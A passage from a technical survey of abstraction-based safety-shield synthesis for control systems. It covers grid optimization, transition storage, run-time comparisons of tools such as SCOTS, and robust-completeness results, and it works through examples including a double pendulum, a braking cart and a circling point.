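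Their example is a double pendulum hanging from a cart. The state is the two angles and the two angular velocities. The input is the cart's acceleration, which takes one of five values between −3.5 and 3.5 times gravity, and the sampling period is 0.01 s. The controller has to move the pendulum from hanging straight down to a position where the inner pole hangs and the outer one stands upright. The model includes uncertain friction and the rounding error of a 14-bit angle sensor.

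The naive grid divides each of the four ranges into 118 intervals. The optimized grid has cells of almost the same volume.

| | Naive grid | Optimized grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (inner angle, outer angle, two velocities) | 118, 118, 118, 118 | 114, 378, 67, 67 |
| Cells | 194 million | 193 million |
| Predicted transitions | 54.6 billion | 30.0 billion |
| Actual transitions | 55.7 billion | 30.3 billion |
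| Memory | 206 GB | 134 GB |
| Processor time | 2.5 hours | 73 minutes |
| Control problem solvable | no | yes |

Dividing the number of transitions by the number of cell-input pairs gives an average of 57 successors per pair on the naive grid and 31 on the optimized one. Only the optimized grid yields a controller, which Weber and colleagues attribute to its having fewer spurious transitions. The prediction was within 2% on these grids and several others they tried.

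The optimized grid divides the outer angle three times as finely and makes the velocity cells 1.8 times as wide. A plausible reason is that the forces on the poles depend strongly on the angles, particularly when the cart accelerates at several times gravity, so states in a wide angle cell spread into many velocity cells. A wide velocity cell causes little spread in the angles because each time step lasts only a hundredth of a second.

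Minimizing E alone can favor extremely elongated cells. For the cart without gusts, E is 4 + 2τη_v/η_p, where η_p and η_v are the cell widths in position and velocity. This keeps falling as cells get longer in position and narrower in velocity, so no shape minimizes it. Longer position cells also increase the braking distance that the shield requires. Weber and colleagues prove that a unique optimum exists if every variable's width spreads to every other variable, directly or through a chain, or if a disturbance or sensor error reaches every variable in this way. The gusts meet the second condition, and with them the best velocity width for cells of the same area as before is 0.097 m/s, so square cells were nearly optimal.

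Even where an optimum exists, E measures only the computation required and the average spread, and does not account for obstacles, narrow corridors or the distance covered while braking. Weber and colleagues capped every side at 0.17, and both velocity sides of the optimized grid lie at that cap. For a shield, the builder should base the cap in each dimension on the largest rounding loss they will accept there.

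### Run times for the same vehicle

The number of transitions roughly predicts memory use. The double-pendulum runs used 3.7 and 4.4 bytes per transition, so a machine with 64 GB can hold about 16 billion transitions. With five inputs and 50 successors per cell-input pair, that allows 64 million cells, or 89 per dimension in a four-dimensional grid.

Run times depend far more on the program. Rungger and Zamani compared three tools on the vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. One of them, the Munich tool, is an unreleased program from the University of the Federal Armed Forces. The run times come from different computers, and Pessoa ran on the slowest.

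| Tool | Transitions (millions) | Building the abstraction (s) | Solving the game (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessoa | 34.0 | 13,509 | 535 |
| SCOTS, obstacles kept in the grid | 37.3 | 100 | 413 |
| SCOTS, obstacles removed | 19.0 | 53 | 210 |
| Munich tool | 28.4 | 2.33 | 0.22 |

Removing the obstacle cells before computing transitions cut every figure for SCOTS roughly in half. The reduction is larger than the obstacles' share of the transitions because SCOTS then also drops every input that may lead from a free cell into an obstacle.

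Pessoa built the abstraction slowly because part of the computation ran in Matlab. Comparing SCOTS with the Munich tool is more informative, since both build the same kind of abstraction. Rungger and Zamani attribute SCOTS's slower construction to the decision diagrams in which it stores transitions. They attribute its slower solution of the game to its algorithm, which goes through the whole transition relation in every round, while the Munich tool works outwards from the target as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm does.

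A safety game allows the same shortcut. The program keeps a list of newly deleted cells and, for each cell, a count of the inputs that have not been ruled out. When it deletes a cell, it looks up the remaining cell-input pairs that may lead there, removes them, and lowers the count of each pair's cell by one. If a count reaches zero, the program adds that cell to the list. It processes each transition only once, however many rounds the plain deletion procedure would have taken, but it needs the transitions sorted by successor, which takes memory.

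On the DC-DC converter safety task, SCOTS took 18 seconds to build the abstraction and 75 seconds to solve the game. Pessoa took 479 and 65 seconds with its model for incrementally stable systems, and 934 and 91 seconds with its more general model. CoSyMA solved its game in 8.3 seconds using a hash table.

### Ways to store the transitions

A hash table stores every transition explicitly, at a position computed from the cell and the input. Lookups are fast and take about the same time whatever the table's size, but memory grows in proportion to the number of transitions.

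A binary decision diagram can be much smaller than an explicit list. It uses binary cell numbers and represents a set of cells as a sequence of yes-or-no questions about their digits, storing repeated parts only once. With 1,024 position cells, for example, one question about the leading digit picks out the left half of the track. For a transition relation, the questions are about the old cell, the input and the new cell.

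The order of the questions strongly affects the size of the diagram. For an input that maps each of the 1,024 cells to itself, the diagram needs 30 questions if they alternate between the digits of the old and new cell, but 3,069 if all the questions about the old cell come first. Zapreev, Verdier and Mazo (2018), in *Optimal symbolic controllers determinization for BDD storage*, note that finding the best order is NP-complete, so tools rely on heuristics. Majumdar and colleagues warn that the relation soon outgrows a computer's working memory even when stored as a decision diagram, and report that version 2.0 of SCOTS dropped decision diagrams because they made it too slow.

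The growth bound always produces a box, so a simpler way to save memory is to store only the box's two corner cells. Memory use then no longer depends on E. On the naive double-pendulum grid, storing 8 bytes for each of the 970 million pairs takes 7.8 GB instead of 206 GB. But the program then can't look up which pairs lead to a deleted cell, so it has to go back to checking the pairs round by round.

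On-the-fly methods store few or no transitions and compute a successor set whenever the game needs it. Storing one bit per cell for the double pendulum takes 24 MB. But the program may have to repeat each simulation every round, so a game with 20 rounds could take up to 20 times as many simulations. Macoveiciuc and Reissig (2023), in *On-the-Fly Symbolic Synthesis With Memory Reduction Guarantees*, present such algorithms for safety and for reaching a target. Their paper on safety alone, *Guaranteed memory reduction in synthesis of correct-by-design invariance controllers*, guarantees a large reduction in storage for general nonlinear systems. The layered method of Hsu and colleagues also computes transitions on demand, and only at the resolution the game is currently exploring in that region.

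Majumdar and colleagues compress the transitions with a neural network. They keep the full list on disk and train the network to predict the successor box of every pair. They then measure the network's errors over all pairs and correct its output so that no transition is missing. On their benchmarks, which involve reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, this reduced the memory needed for synthesis by a factor of 131,000 on average. Training takes extra time, and the correction will generally enlarge the boxes, which adds spurious transitions.

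The largest grid among these examples has 137 billion cells and relies on splitting up the dynamics. Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2019), in *Flexible Computational Pipelines for Robust Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, use it for a simulated lunar lander with six state variables. They build a small transition relation for each variable, which distinguishes cells by at most three of the six variables, and combine these relations one at a time while solving the game, so they never build the joint relation. Building the small relations took 430 seconds, and solving the game took 4,194 seconds on one core of a 2013 laptop.

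This result does not carry over directly to a shield. To save memory, Kim and colleagues coarsened the set of winning cells whenever its decision diagram grew too large, and they stopped after 20 rounds. This is sound for the lander, which has to reach a target, because each round only adds cells from which the controller can already win. In a safety game, cells that remain partway through the deletion procedure may still be deleted later, so the procedure has to run to the end.

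### What faster hardware buys

Computing successor sets is easy to divide among processors because no pair depends on another. The oldest parallel tool here, described in *A Map-Reduce Parallel Approach to Automatic Synthesis of Control Software* (2012), ran on a computer cluster. For an inverted pendulum with 2²⁶ (about 67 million) cells, the computation took about 16 hours on 60 processors, compared with about 25 days on one. Khaled and Zamani (2019) report that the computation times of *pFaces*, which also uses graphics processors and other accelerators, fall by several orders of magnitude as processors are added.

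Each new dimension with k cells multiplies the number of transitions by about 2k, since a typical dimension contributes a factor of 2 to E. A computer that can handle S times as many transitions therefore gains

$$\frac{\log S}{\log 2k}$$

dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension, the cluster's 38-fold speed-up is worth 0.7 of a dimension, a thousandfold improvement 1.3 and a millionfold one 2.6. This also assumes that memory grows along with speed, which more processors alone do not guarantee.

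Some parallel tools for stochastic systems have been applied to models with many more dimensions. *AMYTISS* (Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues, 2020) synthesizes a parking controller for a seven-dimensional model of a car, and *IMPaCT* (2024) includes a 14-dimensional case study. But the number of cells is a better guide to a tool's capacity than the number of dimensions, because a full grid in 14 dimensions has to be very coarse. Ten cells per dimension would make 100 trillion cells.

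Recent run times for SCOTS show that it still reaches its limit at a small number of dimensions. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) reports that SCOTS, on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory, took 2.2 seconds for a two-dimensional pendulum and 1,394 seconds, or 634 times as long, for a four-dimensional robot arm. The paper lists no SCOTS result for two robots with eight state variables between them. If every two extra dimensions multiplied the time by 634, that run would take about 18 years. This is a crude extrapolation, because the tasks and grids differ.

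The paper's own method took 89 seconds for the two robots. It grids only the positions, which halves the number of dimensions. The grid controller steers a small moving zone by choosing its velocity, and a separate feedback law keeps the real system inside the zone despite its inertia. The method requires an actuator for every degree of freedom and extra clearance around obstacles. For the robot arm, the controller covers 15% fewer cells than the one from SCOTS. A learning agent under such a shield would choose the zone's velocity and leave the motor torques to the feedback law.

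## When a finer grid is certain to help, and when it never will

Refining the cart's grid worked because the excess braking distance shrank in proportion to the width of the position cells. The point that circles a disc-shaped obstacle lost all sixteen of its cells, although every state outside the obstacle is safe. When a grid fails, some finer grid is certain to succeed if the real system could stay safe even under a small extra disturbance. The circling point cannot stay safe under any extra disturbance, however small, and no grid of rectangular cells will produce a shield for it.

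### The robustness margin

Suppose that, at the end of every step, an opponent may shift the state by up to δ in each dimension. The robustness margin of a task is the largest δ for which the system can still solve it. (*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* defines a margin for each cell and input, whereas this one belongs to the task as a whole.)

Liu (2017), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, proves that for any two disturbance sizes δ₁ < δ₂ there is a finite abstraction that lies between the system disturbed by δ₁ and the system disturbed by δ₂. A controller for this abstraction also works on the real system under disturbances of up to δ₁. If some controller can handle disturbances of up to δ₂ on the real system, the abstraction has a controller too. Setting δ₁ = 0 shows that every task that can still be solved under some positive disturbance has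 a solution on some finite grid. This property, called robust completeness, holds for any goal that can be stated about a sequence of states, and the system does not have to be incrementally stable.

The theorem also gives a decision procedure that either constructs a controller for disturbances of up to δ₁ or proves that no controller can handle disturbances of up to δ₂. If the margin lies between δ₁ and δ₂, both results are correct and the procedure may return either.

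### How fine the grid has to be

We measure distances by the largest difference in any dimension, and every cell has width η. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the one-step map f. If two states are a distance d apart, the same input takes them to states at most Ld apart. Two inputs a distance d apart, applied to the same state, also lead to states at most Ld apart. Liu assumes that the sets of states and inputs are closed and bounded, so a single L works everywhere and the grid has finitely many cells.

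Now take a state x, an input u, and the listed input nearest to u, at most μ away. The abstraction can differ from the real step in four ways:

- It has to allow for every other state in the cell. These are up to η away from x, which adds Lη.
- It uses the listed input instead of u, which adds Lμ.
- The reachability tool encloses the image with an error of up to ε.
- The abstraction lists whole cells, and a cell may extend up to η beyond the point where the enclosure touches it.

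With the disturbance δ₁ that the builder wants to cover, the total has to fit within δ₂:

$$\delta_1 + L(\eta + \mu) + \eta + \varepsilon \le \delta_2.$$

If it does, every state in every successor cell lies within δ₂ of f(x, u). An opponent with disturbance δ₂ could therefore produce any move the abstraction allows.

For a safety task, let V be the set of states from which the system can be kept safe under disturbances of up to δ₂. Take any safe cell that contains a state x of V. Some input u keeps the next state in V whatever the disturbance, so V contains every state within δ₂ of f(x, u). The successor cells consist only of such states, so they lie inside V. They are then safe cells that contain states of V, and the same argument applies to them. The deletion procedure therefore never removes a safe cell that contains a state of V. If V is not empty, at least one such cell exists, because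 the cell that contains f(x, u) lies inside V.

With a finite list of inputs, μ is zero, provided the margin is also defined over that list. A tool that uses a growth bound has to replace L with the largest row sum of the matrix exponential in the bound. For the hanging pendulum at τ = 1, this sum is 2.72, while L is 1.38, so the guarantee needs smaller cells.

### A worked cell size

This version of the circling-point example has friction and no obstacle. In each period, the point turns 1.2 radians about the origin, and its distance from the origin shrinks by a factor k. It must stay in the square from −2 to 2 in both dimensions.

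A disturbance of δ in each dimension changes the distance from the origin by at most √2δ. From anywhere in the disc of radius 2, the point therefore stays in the disc if 2k + √2δ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least √2(1 − k). The Lipschitz constant is k(cos 1.2 + sin 1.2) = 1.294k. With exact images and δ₁ = 0, cells of the following width are certain to work:

$$\eta = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-k)}{1 + 1.294k}.$$

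| Friction factor k | Margin is at least | Sufficient cell width | Cells in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.139 | 841 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.065 | 3,844 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.0062 | 417,316 |
| 1 (no friction) | 0 | none | – |

For k = 0.8, a much coarser grid is enough. With cells of width 0.5, the square has 64 cells, and all but the four corner cells are in the winning region. Every state outside the corner cells is less than 2.5 from the origin. One step later it is less than 2 away, so it is still in the square and too close to the origin to be in a corner cell. With cells of width 1, the deletion procedure removes all sixteen cells.

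Liu tests the construction on the vehicle that has to reach a target among obstacles. Over one period of 0.3, a heading error adds at most 0.38 times its size to the position error, so L is 1.38. With cells of width 0.2, the formula guarantees a controller only for a task with a margin of at least 0.48. This task cannot have such a margin, because the vehicle moves at most 0.38 per period and an opponent with a disturbance of 0.48 could hold it in place forever. Liu still obtained a controller with this grid, in 16 seconds.

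To cover a disturbance of 0.05 as well, Liu reduced the cell width to 0.05.

| | No disturbance | Disturbance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell width | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| States | 12,880 | 782,691 |
| Transitions | 3.0 million | 1.73 billion |
| Transitions per state | 235 | 2,207 |
| Total time | 16 s | 77 min |

The robust controller also tolerates sensor errors of up to δ/(L + 1), here 0.021, if the builder enlarges the obstacles by the same amount. It failed in a simulation with a disturbance of 0.15, three times what it was built for, though another controller might still work at that level.

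In *Robustly Complete Synthesis of Memoryless Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Reach-and-Stay Specifications*, Li and Liu (2018) also find this kind of criterion too conservative in practice, because it uses the largest Lipschitz constant in the state space. The theorem is more useful as a reason to keep refining the grid than as a way to choose η. A builder can start with large cells and shrink them until synthesis produces a shield, without computing L.

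The sampling period should stay fixed meanwhile, because the margin is per step. For a differential equation with a disturbance of up to δ in its rate of change, the condition in Li and Liu is

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\alpha\,\tau\,\delta}{K e^{\tau}},$$

where ε is now the width of the smallest cells, K bounds how fast the dynamics spread a cell, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error allowed for the cells. For short periods the right-hand side is nearly proportional to τ, so a builder who halves τ also has to halve the cells to keep the guarantee.

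### The rotation that defeats every grid

Without friction, the margin is zero. Each circle inside the square is safe, because the point stays on it forever. But an opponent who can move the point outwards by any fixed amount per step will eventually drive it out of the square. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, and in this case refining the grid never works.

Let R be a rotation about the origin by an angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. Suppose some grid has a non-empty winning region, and let U be the part of the plane that its cells cover. Every state in U must move to a state in U, so R(U) lies inside U. A rotation preserves areas, and U has a finite area, so R(U) must fill all of U except perhaps a set of zero area. But U is a union of finitely many rectangles, so its outline consists of horizontal and vertical segments. The outline of R(U) consists of the same segments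 turned by the angle of R, so the two outlines cannot coincide. The winning region is therefore empty for every grid.

The proof does not depend on the number or size of the cells, which may differ in size, so adding small cells only where they seem necessary does not help either. Better reachability tools do not help because the proof already assumes exact images. Some cells near the corners of the square do contain states that leave it. But every state less than 2 from the origin is safe, so only spurious paths cause the deletion procedure to remove the cells that lie wholly within that distance.

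In Brorholt and colleagues' example, a point turns by about 69 degrees per period, and they remark that finer partitions could still yield a safe strategy. If a point that leaves the square counts as lost, the area argument shows that no grid can yield one. However, their formal definition includes only successors inside the square, so a cell whose states all leave the square has no successors and counts as safe.

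Even under that definition, a finer grid gains very little. States less than 2 from the origin never leave the square, so the area argument still applies to the disc of radius 2, and no cell that overlaps this disc can survive. With cells of width 0.25, the corner cell from 1.75 to 2 in both dimensions does survive, because its whole image has a first coordinate above 2. The resulting shield would cover a few states near the corners and none of the circles that stay in the square. (The example works in polar coordinates, where each circle has a constant radius.)

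The circling point's margin is zero because the point has no inputs. Suppose instead that an agent could multiply the distance from the origin by 0.9 or 1.1 in each period, and that the obstacle has a radius of 1. The agent shrinks the distance whenever it is at least 1.7 and stretches it otherwise. If the distance starts between 1.42 and 2, it is between 1.53 and 1.87 after one step. A disturbance of 0.08 in each dimension changes it by less than 0.12, so it stays between 1.41 and 2. With a slightly smaller disturbance, it would stay in the original range forever. The margin is therefore positive, so some finite grid has a shield.

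### Nested grids and other finer grids

A finer grid is nested in a coarser one if each of its cells lies inside a single coarse cell. Nested refinement never shrinks the winning region if the inputs, period, domain and safe set stay the same. Suppose we cut every cell of the old winning region into its smaller cells. Each smaller cell can use any input that the shield allowed in the old cell, because its image under that input is part of the old cell's image and so lies in the old region. The smaller cells are therefore never deleted.

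This argument works only if the enclosure computed for a small cell lies inside the one computed for the large cell containing it. Exact images, mixed monotonicity and growth bounds with a fixed matrix L all satisfy this. Sampling may not, because a finer grid has new sample points, which can reveal successors that the coarse grid missed. The winning region may then shrink.

SCOTS centres its cells on multiples of the spacing, so halving the spacing does not give a nested grid. A spacing of 1 puts edges at 0.5 and 1.5, and a spacing of 0.5 puts them at 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, so the old edge at 0.5 runs through the middle of a new cell. Dividing the spacing by an odd number, such as three, preserves all the old edges.

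If the grids are not nested, a finer grid can give a worse result. The braking cart needed exactly 50 cm with position cells of 5 mm but 52 cm with cells of 4 mm. Similarly, a corridor that is open on one grid may be closed on a slightly finer one. The robustness theorem limits such losses, because once the cells are fine enough for a given δ₂, the winning region on any grid contains every safe cell that meets V, whether or not the grids are nested.

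### Tasks that must also reach a target

A reach-and-stay task requires the system to enter a target set and remain there forever. The staying part is a safety game inside the target. Li and Liu solve both parts together by repeatedly bisecting unclassified cells until they are narrower than a chosen precision ε. If L is the Lipschitz constant and Lε < δ, the computed region contains every state from which the task can be solved under disturbances of up to δ. It never contains a state from which the undisturbed task is impossible.

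Their example is parallel parking. The vehicle is 2 units long and has to fit between two parked cars, with either 2 or 0.5 units to spare. It must end in a strip 0.1 wide, with its heading within 3 degrees of straight.

| Precision ε | Wide space: cells | Time (s) | Narrow space: cells | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | about 181,000 | 286 | no controller | – |
| 0.04 | 181,000 | 287 | 1.36 million | 564 |
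| 0.02 | 239,000 | 384 | 2.35 million | 1,067 |
| 0.01 | 410,000 | 696 | 2.43 million | 1,223 |

Parking in the narrow space is possible, since a precision of 0.04 solves it, even though 0.06 fails. Precision finer than 0.04 only adds cells close to the boundary of the collision-free region.

Li and Liu warn that the computed region need not converge to the true one as ε goes to zero. The circling point shows how this can happen in a safety task. For every positive δ, the region that is safe under disturbance δ is empty, while the true safe region contains every circle in the square.

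*A Specification-Guided Framework for Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) extends robust completeness to tasks described by deterministic Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read infinite runs. Such a task can require, for example, that the system return to a charging station again and again.

### Random disturbances

For random systems, the corresponding abstraction stores a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition. Meng and Liu (2023), in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, consider systems with Gaussian noise and an additional disturbance of unknown distribution. In their theorem, δ₁ and δ₂ limit the average size of this disturbance. With n dimensions, inputs spaced μ apart and a computing error of ε, their condition becomes

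$$(4 + \sqrt{2n})\,\eta + L\mu + \varepsilon \le \delta_2 - \delta_1.$$

In two dimensions, with a finite list of inputs and no computing error, a gap of 0.06 between the two disturbances requires cells of width 0.01. The condition has no term for how f spreads the states of a cell, because the proof compares transitions from whole cells. A guarantee for each state separately would presumably need the extra Lη from the deterministic case.

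For random systems, the larger disturbance has to be random too. Meng and Liu (2022) point out in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* that shifting the state by a fixed unknown amount, which is enough in the deterministic theorem, does not work for these systems. The probability bounds also admit distributions that are not shifted copies of the original.

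These results are about the probability of completing a task, and they don't give a shield that keeps a system with Gaussian noise safe forever. If the noise acts in every state of a bounded region, the system has at least some fixed chance of leaving the region at each step, so the probability that it stays forever is zero. A builder who wants such a shield has to assume bounded noise and treat it as a disturbance.

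### What an empty winning region proves

An empty winning region by itself proves only that the margin is small compared with the cells. With exact images and a finite list of inputs, the margin must be less than (1 + L)η. For the frictionless point on cells of width 1, this bound is 2.29, which is uninformative because a disturbance of just over 2 can already push any state out of the square in one step.

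The bound can be informative on a fine grid. *ROCS* (Li and Liu, 2018) presents a tool that uses the same bisection method. In its safety example, the two state variables of a DC-DC converter must stay in a box of 0.4 by 0.08. The tool finds no controller at precisions coarser than 0.0063, so with L = 1.0737 the task has no solution under disturbances above 0.0068. The height of the box alone would only rule out disturbances above 0.04.

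The success at finer precisions does not show that the converter tolerates a disturbance of 0.0068, or any disturbance at all. To show that, the builder has to include a disturbance δ₁ in the successor sets and solve the game again.

To prove that no controller exists, we need a different game, in which the agent chooses the successor as well as the input. The deletion procedure then removes a cell only if all its successors, under every input, lie outside the current set. A cell that contains a truly safe state always survives. If this optimistic game removes every cell, no controller with the same inputs can keep the system safe from any starting state, and no finer grid will change that. On the cart's 0.3 m track with 10 cm cells, the ordinary game removes every cell, but the optimistic game keeps the cells in which the cart is standing still. The ordinary game's empty winning region is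 therefore no evidence that the track is too short.

Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, prove that for undisturbed systems with finitely many inputs, the cells left by such a procedure shrink to exactly the true safe region as the precision increases. If the true safe region is empty, the optimistic game therefore becomes empty at some finite precision. So refinement eventually produces a shield if the margin is positive, and a proof of impossibility if no state can be kept safe.

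The remaining systems can be kept safe but have no margin. On some of them, such as the frictionless point, neither game is ever conclusive, because the ordinary game removes every cell on every grid and the optimistic game always keeps some. Testing finitely many grids cannot distinguish this case from one with a very small positive margin. If this pattern persists through several rounds of refinement, the builder should check the model for a quantity that no input can correct, such as the radius of the circling point, before refining again.

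## Getting more precision without refining the whole grid

No rectangular grid in x and y can produce a shield for the circling point. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by using each state's angle and distance from the origin as coordinates. The disc-shaped obstacle then becomes a strip with a straight edge, and every trajectory runs parallel to that edge. No cell outside the strip has a successor inside it, so the deletion procedure removes nothing and a coarse grid is enough.

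### Changing coordinates

Nobody has to rewrite the equations of motion for this. Let T be the map from the original coordinates to the new ones, and let f(X, u) be the set that the real system reaches from a set X under input u. The successor set of a cell c in the new coordinates is

$$F(c,u) = \{\,c' : c' \cap T\bigl(f(T^{-1}(c),u)\bigr) \neq \varnothing\,\}.$$

The tool maps the cell c back to the original coordinates, computes its successors there and maps the result forward again. A sampling tool does this point by point. A tool that encloses sets must also enclose the curved set T⁻¹(c), or it may miss successors. At runtime, the shield applies T to the measured state and looks up the cell, so the agent can keep learning in the original coordinates.

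T may map several original states to the same point. If that point is in cell c, T⁻¹(c) contains all of those states, which can give c more successors. Brorholt and colleagues mark a cell as safe if it lies in the image of the safe set, but an unsafe state may have the same image as a safe one. The builder should therefore mark c as safe only if every state in T⁻¹(c) is safe.

Brorholt and colleagues tried three systems.

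| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | Angle, radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle, distance from a fitted curve | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The savings are approximate because the grid sizes were chosen to make the plotted shields look alike, and each shield in a pair allows some actions that the other doesn't.

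The satellite is the circling point with two extra inputs, which move it inwards or outwards by 1% per period. It gains less than the circling point from the change to polar coordinates because most of its obstacles are off-centre and still have curved outlines in those coordinates. Around the central obstacle, the polar grid recovers a ring of cells that the x–y grid loses, in which flying straight ahead is safe. The polar shield also left the agent more useful choices. An agent that had to visit randomly placed destinations earned a return of 1.50 under the polar shield, 0.79 under the x–y shield and 1.12 with no shield.

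The ball's energy is a good coordinate because it stays constant in free fall, but the choice of second coordinate also matters. If the second coordinate is height, no cell is winning in the safety game, because a rising ball and a falling ball can have the same energy and height.

For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful constant, so they found a transformation by experiment. A 20 × 20 grid in angle θ and angular velocity ω loses every cell if the deletion procedure runs to the end. They stopped it after three rounds, when the remaining cells still showed the rough shape of the safe region. They then fitted a cubic q(θ) to the midpoints between the region's upper and lower boundaries and replaced ω with ω − q(θ). A grid in the new coordinates, also with 400 cells, produced a shield. A poor fit would make the shield less permissive but not unsafe, because the deletion procedure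 runs to the end on the new grid.

The cart on its track also has a useful coordinate, namely the point where full braking would bring it to rest:

$$s = p + \tfrac{1}{2}v|v|.$$

Braking leaves s unchanged until the cart changes direction, so the abstraction no longer rounds up the distance at every step. With τ = 0.1 s and cells of 10 cm in s and 0.1 m/s in velocity, the shield requires 2.1 m of free track for a cart moving at just under 2 m/s. The position grid, also with 4,000 cells, required 3 m, and the real cart needs 2 m. The shield still requires an extra 10 cm because the wall is curved in the new coordinates and cuts through some of the cells next to it.

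Sometimes a variable can be left out of the grid. A pole balanced on a cart moves the same way whatever the cart's position and velocity, so the shield needs only two of the four state variables. At 30 cells per variable, including the other two would increase the grid from 900 cells to 810,000. Uppaal Coshy lets the user omit variables and fixes each omitted variable at its initial value. Brorholt and colleagues consider this appropriate for a variable that always has the same value when the agent acts, or that only records performance. Omitting a variable that affects safety can make the shield unsound.

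### Small cells only where large ones fail

A change of coordinates still leaves all cells the same size, although many of them may be far from any obstacle. The layered method of Hsu and colleagues, which doubles the cell width and the sampling period together, uses small cells only where it has to. Their tool, MASCOT, begins with the whole safe set and repeats the following round:

1. On the coarsest layer, find the cells with an input that leads back into the current region after one period.
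2. In the rest of the region, compute transitions on the next finer layer and look for such cells there.
3. Continue down to the finest layer, and discard whatever no layer could keep.

MASCOT records the result on the finest grid and starts the next round from the coarsest layer. It stops when a round discards no cells. Hsu and colleagues prove that the final region includes every cell that is winning when only the finest grid is used.

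This method was tested on a DC-DC converter whose finest grid has 640,000 cells. With six layers, most of the safe set needed only the two coarsest, whose cells are 16 and 32 times as wide as the finest. With many layers, the computation was much faster than SCOTS, but with only one it was slightly slower because of the extra bookkeeping. An eighth layer would not have helped because its cells were too coarse to control.

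*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* gives separate times for computing transitions and solving the game. Its example is a unicycle that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle.

| Method | Computing transitions (s) | Solving the game (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine grid | 2,590 | 818 | 3,408 |
| Three layers, all transitions computed first | 2,628 | 73 | 2,701 |
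| Three layers, transitions computed on demand | 588 | 21 | 609 |

Using three layers makes the game faster to solve, but most of the time goes into computing transitions, and the only way to reduce that time is to compute them on demand. For a pure safety task, precomputing all the layers is always slower than using the finest grid alone. The advantage of computing on demand disappears when obstacles are everywhere. With 20 obstacles, the tool explored the whole fine grid and was slightly slower than with precomputed layers.

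A learning agent has fewer choices under such a shield because, in a coarse cell, it must hold its input for that layer's longer period. In the six-layer converter, this period is up to 32 times the shortest one. The published algorithm picks a single input for each cell, so building a shield requires changing it to store every input that passes the same test.

### Cells of other shapes, and cells that overlap

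Cells do not have to be rectangular. Calbert, Egidio and Jungers (2024), in *Smart abstraction based on iterative cover and non-uniform cells*, use ellipsoids and choose the shape of each one to fit the system's motion. They grow a tree of cells backwards from a target. At each step they pick a state and find the nearest existing ellipsoid. They then solve a convex optimization problem to find a large ellipsoid around the state and a feedback law that sends every point in it into the existing ellipsoid. If the new ellipsoid touches an obstacle, they shrink it, and the same feedback law still works. The tree is complete when one ellipsoid contains all the starting states.

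Each cell has exactly one successor under its feedback law, so the opponent can't choose which cell comes next. Because the tree covers only the region around promising routes, extra dimensions should also add less computation than on a full grid. But a route to a target isn't a shield, because the agent would have to follow the feedback law and most safe states may lie outside the tree. In a shielded system, the method seems better suited as a fallback controller that takes over when the agent proposes an unsafe action.

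Overlapping boxes can also save work on an ordinary grid. If a small cell lies inside two larger boxes, all its successors belong to the successor sets of both, so the tool can keep just the cells that the two sets have in common. Kim and colleagues used this for their lunar lander, with two coarse grids offset from each other. If the two grids are offset by half a cell in every dimension, each small cell is the overlap of one box from each grid. With p small cells along each of N dimensions, counting both states and inputs, the number of simulations falls from pᴺ to

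$$2\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^{N} = \frac{p^N}{2^{N-1}}.$$

For three state variables and two inputs, this is one sixteenth. The successor sets may be somewhat larger than those computed for each small cell separately.

A builder can also choose the boxes at random. Kim and colleagues tried this on a vehicle that has to reach a target, where a full set would take 12 million simulations. The region from which the vehicle could reach the target grew as they added boxes, and they show results for 3,000 and 6,000 boxes. A builder can stop adding boxes at any point, because the abstraction treats every input without a computed successor set as unavailable.

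Another approach splits only the cells that are too coarse. Model checkers often use counterexamples to find them, but Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017), in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis*, point out that a counterexample in a control problem is a tree of moves rather than a single path, which makes it much harder to tell which cell to split. They instead start with a given sequence of coarse cells that the system should visit and work backwards, splitting cells whose size prevents the next step. A safety shield has no such sequence, so it would need a different rule for choosing which cells to split.

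### Splitting the system into parts

None of these methods makes a full grid in ten dimensions feasible to compute. If the system consists of loosely connected parts, the builder can solve a separate game for each. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) gives each part its own inputs and its own state variables to control. When solving one part's game, the builder assumes that the other parts stay within their safe ranges. Variables that the part does not model may take any value in those ranges, and the other parts' inputs may take any permitted value. These assumptions are sound together because all parts start safe and each one keeps its own variables safe for the next step.

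A part may also model some variables that it does not control. Meyer and colleagues tested this on a ring of four heated rooms, each with its own permitted temperature range. The table gives the number of winning cells and the computation time with four heater settings per room.

| Intervals per room | Cells | One game for the building | One game per room, with neighbours' temperatures | One game per room, own temperature only |
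|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 525 (5.5 s) | 0 (0.20 s) | 0 (0.07 s) |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,900 (210 s) | 8,710 (0.56 s) | 0 (0.06 s) |
| 20 | 160,000 | 145,180 (5.1 h) | 143,480 (3.8 s) | 0 (0.44 s) |

On the finest grid, the single game has 41 million cell-input pairs, while the four games with neighbours' temperatures have 128,000 in total. Using the four games instead loses only 1.2% of the winning cells.

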